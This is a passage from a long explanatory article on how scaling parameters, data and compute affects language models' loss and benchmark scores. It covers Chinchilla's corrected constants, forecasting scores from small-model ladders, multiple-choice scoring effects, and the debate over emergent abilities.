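# Does Scaling Improve the Cognitive Performance of Large Language Models, and Does It Exceed Human Benchmarks?

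## What do scale, a benchmark score and a human baseline mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers start with a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and an algorithm tunes those numbers on an enormous body of writing to improve the predictions. Since about 2020, companies have built these models on a steadily larger scale, and scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and reasoning have risen over the same years. The larger scale may have caused the higher scores, and the best models may now outperform people, but both claims depend on what got larger, what a test score measures and which people took the test.

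### Parameters, tokens and compute

"Scale" refers to three quantities. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens in the training text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication.

A rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, relates training compute (C) to the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To predict one token, the network performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass through the network to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations. The total is therefore about six operations per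 parameter per token.

For GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, 6ND gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) got 3.14 × 10²³ because they used the unrounded parameter count, 174.6 billion. The rule ignores some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, but the error is small. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) made a fuller count for six models and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure.

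People often describe a model's size by N alone, which can be very misleading. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists the training compute of several open models, including Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is nearly three times as much compute as GPT-3 used, for a model with less than a fortieth of the parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the N in the formula is their number of active parameters. Trinity Large, in the same list, has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion at a time.

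### The law of loss

In training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.0 means that the true next token typically had a probability of about 13.5%.

Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss falls along a power law as N, D or C grows, as long as the other quantities don't limit it. Under a power law, each doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor. For parameters, that factor was 0.95, so each doubling cut the loss by 5%. The reduction was small but very regular, which lets a developer predict the result of a large training run from small ones.

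A pure power law would eventually carry the loss to zero, which Kaplan and colleagues recognised could not happen. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, put a floor into the formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many words could follow a phrase such as "she opened the". A/N^a is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

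The formula helps developers decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute, C, between model size and data. The lowest loss lies somewhere between a large model trained on little data and a small model trained on a lot, but the two teams disagreed about where. For ten times the compute, the 2020 results implied a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues, with more than 400 training runs, concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. They traced much of the gap to the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which training makes smaller and smaller adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be and data look less valuable than it was. Most of the 2020 models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

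The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours of the dots in a figure, and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.35 |
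| b | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The original constants were faulty because the fitting program stopped too early, as the DeepMind team later confirmed, and because the paper rounded them too coarsely. Correcting them supports the paper's original conclusion. The faulty constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods and the 20 per parameter they had used. The new constants imply about 20. They are still somewhat uncertain, since the standard error on B alone is about 1,300.

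DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla illustrate the formula. They used roughly the same compute, but Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, Gopher's penalty is 0.05 for size and 0.13 for data, which gives a predicted loss of 2.00. Chinchilla's penalties are both 0.08, and its predicted loss is 1.97. Chinchilla should therefore predict text slightly better with a quarter of the parameters, and it also did better on tests. Gopher had too little training data, and adding parameters would have helped it little.

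Such a formula may not hold outside the range of the runs it was fitted to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models because the slope differs from one experimental regime to another, and Hoffmann and colleagues noticed some curvature at the upper end of their data. A more basic limit is that these laws describe loss and don't include test scores.

### What happens after pre-training

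Everything so far concerns pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In post-training, developers then train the base model further on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on problems whose solutions a program can check.

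Post-training also uses compute, which the calculation for GPT-3 above leaves out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts this compute separately. Training on example answers takes the usual 6 operations per parameter per token. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes attempts and training favours the successful ones, takes 8 or 10, because writing the attempts requires compute as well as learning from them.

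Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Each token it reads or writes takes roughly 2N operations, so writing a 10,000-token chain of reasoning requires about a hundred times as much compute as writing a 100-token answer. The parameters do not change, so the same model, with the same N, D and C, can get quite different scores depending on how long it works on each question. A comparison between a 2020 score and a 2026 score reflects differences in all three kinds of compute.

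### What a score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the share of correct answers. MMLU, for years the standard example, has multiple-choice questions with four options in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to virology.

When each question has four options, blind guessing earns 25% on average. This is the chance level, and a score is hard to interpret without it. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Gopher scored 25.0% in abstract algebra and 23.7% in high-school mathematics. These scores are about what guessing would earn, so they are no evidence that the model could do the questions at all. Luck also affects scores on small tests. On 100 such questions, a pure guesser will score between about 17% and 33% about 95% of the time.

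One way to correct for guessing is to subtract the chance level from the score and divide by one minus the chance level. The result is the score's position between chance (0) and perfect (1). A score of 60% becomes 0.47 on four-option questions and 0.20 on true-or-false questions. When the model must write its own answer, the chance level is usually close to zero, so the correction hardly changes the score.

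Chance also helps explain why accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when researchers plot it against compute on an axis where each step is a tenfold increase. The curve starts flat because very weak models all score near the chance level. It climbs as models begin to get questions of medium difficulty right, then flattens again when the only questions left are the hardest ones and those whose official answer is wrong.

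Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted S-curves of this kind to thousands of post-trained models on six benchmarks. Models with equal pre-training compute differ widely in their scores, so the team fitted the score that only about 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. They then checked each curve against models that came out later. The S-curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute and 2.4 for a more flexible rising curve. The S-curve is therefore a good, simple description, but these data barely favour it over the more flexible curve. It is also not fixed on every test, since in mathematics the whole curve moved upwards over time, which means that newer models scored higher with the same compute.

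An invented example makes the consequences easier to see. Suppose that a four-option test has a chance level of 0.25 and that scale can add at most 0.70 to it, so that the ceiling is 0.95. Let the midpoint lie at 10²³ FLOP and the slope be 1.5 per tenfold increase in compute. Then

score = 0.25 + 0.70 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (log₁₀ C − 23)))

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score (invented example) |
|---|---|
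| 10²² | 0.38 |
| 10²³ | 0.60 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.82 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.92 |

A tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 22 points in the middle of the curve but by only about 10 near the top. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ also takes a hundred times as much additional compute as going from 10²² to 10²³. The slowdown comes entirely from the ceiling of the test. The underlying process is the same in every row, although the last two rows alone could suggest that scaling had begun to fail.

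One more step, to 10²⁶ FLOP, would add less than 3 points. On a test of 200 questions, that is about the size of the sampling error in the difference between two models' scores, so the test could no longer reliably distinguish the models and would be saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point where the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation.

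MMLU has reached, or nearly reached, the first of these states. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models score above 90, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. The paper adds that developers can have other reasons for omitting a score, such as cost or marketing.

### Cognitive performance and the human baseline

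"Cognitive performance" here means success at tasks that require knowledge, reasoning, memory or language when people do them, regardless of how a model does them. A person who multiplies two long numbers correctly has probably carried digits from column to column. A model may reach the same product another way, but it gets the same score. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) warns against assuming from the start that a model's behaviour fits our intuitions about human behaviour, and against treating a benchmark result as the ability itself. A good mark in a mathematics test is evidence of mathematical ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on the test.

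A human baseline is a score attributed to people on a benchmark, which researchers compare with models' scores. It means little without a description of the people and the conditions. For this reason, *BetterBench* (2024) asks whether the people were average or expert and how their performance was measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology evaluations, likewise asks how many people took part and what resources they had.

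## Does a larger model score higher when it is trained the same way?

Scaling laws describe loss, and a lower loss does not guarantee a higher test score. To find out whether scale also raises scores, a developer can train several models the same way, varying only their size or the amount of training text, and give them all the same tests. If the larger models score higher, scale is the likely cause. Comparing models from different companies or years can't isolate the effect of scale, because their data and training methods also differ.

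Such experiments provide evidence about whether scores rise with scale, and whether developers can forecast the rise on a particular test before they train the large model. A score may rise a lot without following any curve that the small models suggested, so scores can improve with scale even when developers can't predict by how much.

### GPT-3 and Chinchilla

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave all eight the same tests. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with size whether the prompt contained no solved examples, one, or several. It rose fastest with several, so the larger models also made better use of the examples. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, reprints these averages.

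All eight models read the same 300 billion tokens, so the largest used about 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest. The experiment is good evidence for the first claim but weak evidence for the second, because an average over 42 tests can rise smoothly while scores on some of them jump, stall or fall. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI could have gained more accuracy by using the same compute to train on more text.

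Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind addressed that last point by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU and Gopher about 60%. On a scale corrected for guessing, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score, Chinchilla scored 0.57 and Gopher 0.47, so dividing the compute better between parameters and text raised the score by 0.10. Gopher still did better in four of the 57 subjects.

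Chinchilla also outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens. By the 6ND rule, Megatron-Turing NLG used nearly 50% more compute than Chinchilla. Its developers used their own data and methods, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with Gopher, but it supports the same conclusion. As with GPT-3, more parameters raise scores when the data stay the same, but a smaller model can still outscore a larger one if it is trained on enough additional text.

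### Forecasting a score from small models

Training a large model is expensive, so developers would like to know its test scores in advance. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a four-step method to try to forecast the scores of two models in the open OLMo 2 family. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion.

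1. Train a "ladder" of 16 small models on the same mixture of text as the large ones. The ladder had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four amounts of text for each size, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter.

2. Measure each small model's task loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The team then fitted the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for ordinary loss, with new constants for every test.

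3. Fit an S-curve from task loss to accuracy:

   accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L is the task loss. The constants a, b, k and L₀ are again specific to the test, and a and b here are not the exponents in the loss formula. The team had about 1,400 points for fitting this curve because they also tested the small models many times during training.

4. Put the large model's N and D into the first formula to get a task loss, and put that loss into the second formula to get an accuracy.

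Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the two large models together. The extrapolation was long, since the 7-billion-parameter model used roughly 80 times as much compute as the most compute-intensive model in the ladder, and the 13-billion-parameter model about 200 times as much.

The table gives the errors that Bhagia and colleagues found, each as a percentage of the large model's actual accuracy.

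| Test | Subject | Error, 7B model | Error, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| MMLU | 57 school and professional subjects | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | Likely continuations of a scene | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy | School science, easier questions | 9.4% | 11.4% |
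| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science, harder questions | 16.9% | 17.5% |

On the first four tests, the forecasts came within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy. On the two ARC tests, the forecasts were too low, because scale raised the large models' scores by more than the team had expected from the small models.

The poor forecasts were mostly on noisy tests. The team measured how much the task loss of one of its largest small models varied over the last ten checkpoints, the copies saved during training. Across ten tests, the more the loss varied, the worse the S-curve predicted the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a few lucky or unlucky answers can shift its score. Two of the ten tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, were so noisy that the team left them out of the main results,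 which makes the forecasts in the table look slightly more accurate.

The forecasts also apply to a particular scoring method, which counts the answer whose text the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. It is more common to show the model all the options and have it answer with a letter. Models can do this only once they have several billion parameters, so a ladder that stops at 1.3 billion provides little to extrapolate from. Bhagia and colleagues therefore did not forecast scores in the letter format in their main results.

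### A direct law from compute to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dropped the intermediate loss. At Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, 130 experiments in all, and fitted a formula that goes straight from compute to accuracy:

−log Q = A / C^α

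Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The formula holds for a fixed ratio of training data to model size. The team used 20 tokens per parameter, about the best ratio in the Chinchilla work.

Under this law, every tenfold increase in compute divides −log Q by the same number. As an invented example, suppose each tenfold increase halves −log Q and the corrected accuracy is 0.30 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

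| Training compute (FLOP) | −log Q | Corrected accuracy (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4.82 | 0.01 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.41 | 0.09 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 10²¹ | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 10²² | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 10²³ | 0.15 | 0.86 |

The accuracy starts near zero, climbs steeply and flattens, so a formula with only two constants produces the S-shape that test scores usually follow.

To test the law, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to training runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then used it to forecast the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The error was smallest on SciQ, a science test, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points. A more flexible formula, which allows the curve to bend at one point, had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points.

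The Apple team also fitted two-step methods to its own runs. Those methods missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. The team attributes this to errors in the predicted loss carrying over into the predicted accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues had found the reverse, with an average error above 30 points when they predicted accuracy from N and D in one step. But they extrapolated by a factor of 200, compared with 6.7 at Apple, and to models with several hundred tokens per parameter, where the ladder had stopped at 200 tokens per parameter. Neither result shows that one method is better in general. Apple's smaller errors also don't make its law the more impressive forecast, because its test was far easier.

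A second version of the formula allows the ratio of data to size to vary:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

Its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. The formula has separate terms for parameters and data, so more of one can't remove the shortfall caused by too little of the other. This extends Chinchilla's lesson from a single pair of models to a grid of them.

The content of the training text matters too. The team trained another set of models on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Scores on eight of the benchmarks still rose well above chance, and the law fitted them. On the mathematics and programming tests, however, these models stayed at chance, so within that range more compute did not improve skills that the training text barely covered. The models in the main series, which were trained on text that included mathematics and program code, did learn those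 tasks.

A law fitted to one family of models may also fail on another. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted a direct law that multiplies two factors, one for training compute and one for prompt length, because additional examples in a prompt help only a model that can use them. They fitted it to versions of two Llama 2 models from Meta, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so compute varied by a factor of only two.

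Montgomery and colleagues then tried the law on five other models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the forecasts for arithmetic, common sense and translation were all within about 3 points. On common sense, Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, scored 26 points above the forecast, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored 10 points below it. The forecasts were most accurate where the training recipe was most similar, which is also the reason for holding the recipe fixed.

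### Where the forecasts fail

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed results from a 2024 project led by Samir Gadre that tested models of many sizes on 46 tasks. They checked whether scores follow a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential, as several earlier teams had reported. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted such a line closely. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, rose and fell, or got worse as the loss improved.

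The 39% is the share of tasks whose scores follow a straight line, and the remaining 61% include tasks on which the better models did score higher. Lourie and colleagues put a task in a separate "breakthrough" group if an S-curve described it better than a line. Scores on these tasks rise, perhaps by a great deal, but a straight line fitted to the small models would not predict the rise. The figure is therefore strong evidence against using a linear forecast for every task, but much weaker evidence against the claim that scale raises scores. Tasks with falling scores do count against that claim, and a later section discusses them.

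Lourie and colleagues also compared the Gadre results with those of another project, led by Ian Magnusson, on the tasks the two had in common. MMLU scores rose in both, but the shape of the rise and the amount of noise differed greatly. On CommonsenseQA, the Gadre models' scores went up and down while the Magnusson models' scores improved steadily. The Gadre project's software offered fewer answer choices, though, and the two projects also used different prompts and model designs. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the Magnusson models showed no trend. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to the models' narrow range, since they had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters and therefore fairly similar losses. The Gadre models covered a wider range and did show a trend.

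Some irregularities in scaling come from errors in a test's answer key. One version of the testing software contained wrong answers for Social IQa, which the software's developers later corrected. The Gadre project had used the faulty version for at least some of its experiments, so Lourie and colleagues excluded Social IQa from their analysis.

Their other objection is that the text used to measure loss can change which models look better. When models are trained on different texts, researchers compute each model's loss on the same sample of writing. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. When they measured loss on web text, both groups had the same HellaSwag score at any given loss. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models appeared far better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of questions in conversation,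 changing the sample reversed which group looked better.

These plots show the same models and scores and differ only in the horizontal axis. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses general loss to forecast scores or to choose between training texts. It is less of a problem for the Apple law, which has compute on the horizontal axis, and the ladder method avoids part of it by measuring loss on the correct answers to the test.

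### Why multiple-choice marking hides the trend

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the irregularity to how multiple-choice tests are scored, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. The model assigns a probability to the text of each option, out of everything it could write. The test software then divides each probability by the total for the listed options, so that the shares add up to one, and marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

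Accuracy depends on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options as well as on the probability it gives the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a 40% probability on a four-option question. It gets the question right if the other three options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 50%.

A larger model can get a question wrong that a smaller model got right, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong answer 0.015. The larger model doubles the first to 0.04 and triples the second to 0.045, so the software marks it wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. That makes sense if larger models get better at recognising plausible answers, including the plausible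 wrong ones that test writers invent.

They measured how much each scoring step weakens the trend by calculating, for each question, the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced the share of such questions to 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

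Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the gains and losses from these shifts need not cancel out over a long test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them can overtake the correct answer. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether anyone can do so accurately.

The ladder experiments suggest that this will be difficult. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a version of task loss that takes the wrong answers into account. It improved the forecasts for ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA, but for the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU average, it raised the forecast error to 18.3%, from 1.3% with the simpler loss that ignores wrong answers. A forecast for a whole test can evidently be good even when the trend on individual questions is lost, at least when the test is as long as MMLU.

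### How far the findings conflict

These papers' titles seem to contradict each other mostly because the teams used different benchmarks and different standards for a good fit. Lourie and colleagues required a straight line against transformed loss, while Krajewski and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve against compute, so the same benchmark could easily fail the first standard and pass the second. The 46 tasks in the Gadre project included many from BIG-Bench, a large and very mixed collection, whereas the Apple team chose twelve popular benchmarks. When fitting its law, the Apple team also discarded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance because it considered such scores too noisy. This is reasonable for describing a rise that has begun, but it means a developer can't use the law to predict when scores on a hard task will first rise above chance.

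The Apple formula can't describe a falling score either, because the accuracy it predicts always rises with compute. Its good fit therefore applies only to tests where scores already rise that way. Krajewski and colleagues accept much of this, describing their law as conditional on the data mixture and training recipe, and reliable only above a level of compute that differs between tasks. Lourie and colleagues agree that predictable scaling often exists, and ask researchers to check for it in each new setting. The two groups disagree mostly about what to assume before checking. On that question the evidence favours caution, because even changing the number of answer choices may have altered a trend.

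The two sides are much closer on whether scores rise at all. In the controlled experiments, more compute raised accuracy on most established tests of knowledge and reasoning, as long as the training text covered the subject and the models were scoring clearly above chance. This was true of the GPT-3 average, every benchmark in the main Apple series, and the tests where the ladder forecast was badly wrong.

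These experiments are small by the standards of the best current models. The largest model for which Bhagia and colleagues made a forecast had 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, which is about four times the compute of GPT-3, and the errors were larger than for the smaller models. Krajewski and colleagues recount an older forecast for a frontier model. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to forecast its success rate on a set of programming problems. The overall trend was smooth, although larger models did worse on some problems. Apple's law, like the ladder, describes models after pre-training alone. Its developers expect that instruction tuning and preference training could change the accuracies enough to require new terms in the formula.

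## Do abilities appear suddenly with scale, and do any scores fall?

Forecasts from small models work best on tasks that those models can already do a little. On some tasks, every small model scores at chance and then a larger one does far better, so developers have had no trend to help them predict what the next model will be able to do. Scale usually helps, but on a few tasks larger models do worse than small ones.

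### Abilities that smaller models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They conclude that nobody can predict such an ability just by extending the trend from smaller models. On a graph of score against compute, scores stay near chance up to some threshold and then climb steeply.

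One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train. In LaMDA, a family of Google models, scores didn't rise until about 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task.

Another case is Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing earns 50%, and the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better when given one solved example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was the problem and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored above chance without that change. Chance-level scores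 in smaller models are therefore weak evidence that a larger model will fail too.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the metric. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if all five are right. If each token is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵.

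| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 3.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.25 to 0.50 removes 1.25 errors from the average answer but barely changes the score. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.80 removes 1.5 errors and increases the score by 30 percentage points. A small test makes the contrast look even sharper. On 100 questions, a model in the top row has a more than 90% chance of getting every answer wrong, which would make it seem to have no ability at all. Errors in real answers aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

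"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It used four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens had to be added, deleted or replaced to correct them, performance improved steadily with size. A test with many more questions showed that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right.

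They also examined the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and ordinary multiple-choice marking. That share alone doesn't prove much, because popular scoring rules would account for most results of any kind. Better evidence is that the jumps disappeared when the team rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer.

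This makes a sudden jump in the score weaker evidence of a sudden change in the model. The exact-match score is still valid, since a person who needs a correct sum gains little from four correct digits out of five. An ability can become useful quite suddenly even if the model improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues also say they have not ruled out real emergent abilities.

The two sides agreed on more than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues had already measured loss on six of their BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They had also argued that strict marking of long answers can't explain the jumps on classification tasks, where the answer may be a single letter, and that they had not been able to predict from the smooth loss where a score would take off.

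### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them twelve tests at regular points in training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. That figure is specific to this team's text and tokens, so it can't be compared with the losses given earlier for Gopher and Chinchilla.

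The team then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and the turning point remained. The Brier evidence is mixed because that score was already improving before the threshold, although it can improve without the model gaining any knowledge. Lower Brier scores are better, and on a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an expected score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Both models give the correct answer an average probability of 25%, so a rise in that measure is more convincing evidence of knowledge.

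Past the threshold, though, scores climbed gradually. Du and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that a flat trend can be followed by a rise, but give little support to the idea that the rise is instantaneous.

Most scaling studies train one model at each size, so they can't show how much results vary between training runs, which is another source of jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40 digits. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The split persisted under a continuous error measure, so the marking rule alone didn't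 cause it.

As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A developer who trains one model at each size could easily see the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, although the chance of success rose by only 20 percentage points. There was also a real threshold, since highly successful runs appeared only once the models had three layers, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

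Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on MMLU. They took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU examples. When the examples made up 10% of the mixture, one group of runs scored near 0% and the other 25% or more. With the same mixture, all runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. Much of this difference came from whether the runs learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Retraining part of a finished model is also only a substitute for training it repeatedly from the beginning, which would have taken far more computation.

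*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) examines what happens inside models when an ability appears. The study used five sizes of Pythia, an open family of models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from run to run. The probability of the correct next number stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model.

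The rise coincided with a change in attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens. Some attention heads, the units that perform attention, shifted from attending almost evenly to the whole prompt to attending mainly to the tokens needed for copying. To test whether this shift caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns from just after the jump into the copy of the model from just before it. Inserting the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain. The models are tiny by current standards and each task was a single prompt, but the result is hard to attribute to the metric because the probability itself jumped.

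*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, likewise concludes that metrics explain some reported cases of sudden improvement but not others. The remaining evidence for sharp change comes largely from single training runs, so it concerns training time more than model size. But if larger models tend to learn a skill earlier, more of them will have learned it by the end of a training run of fixed length. Each model can then learn the skill abruptly, while the odds of learning it rise only gradually with scale. This account fits the small models well, but it is hard to check for frontier models because training even one is extremely expensive.

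### Predicting a jump from weaker models

Even a steep rise in scores may be predictable if enough models fall along it. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used 77 existing base models from 21 families to avoid the cost of training new ones.

1. Collect every model's scores on common benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test.

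2. Use principal component analysis to replace these scores with three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃. Each is a weighted combination of the benchmark scores, and together they account for about 97% of the variation between models.

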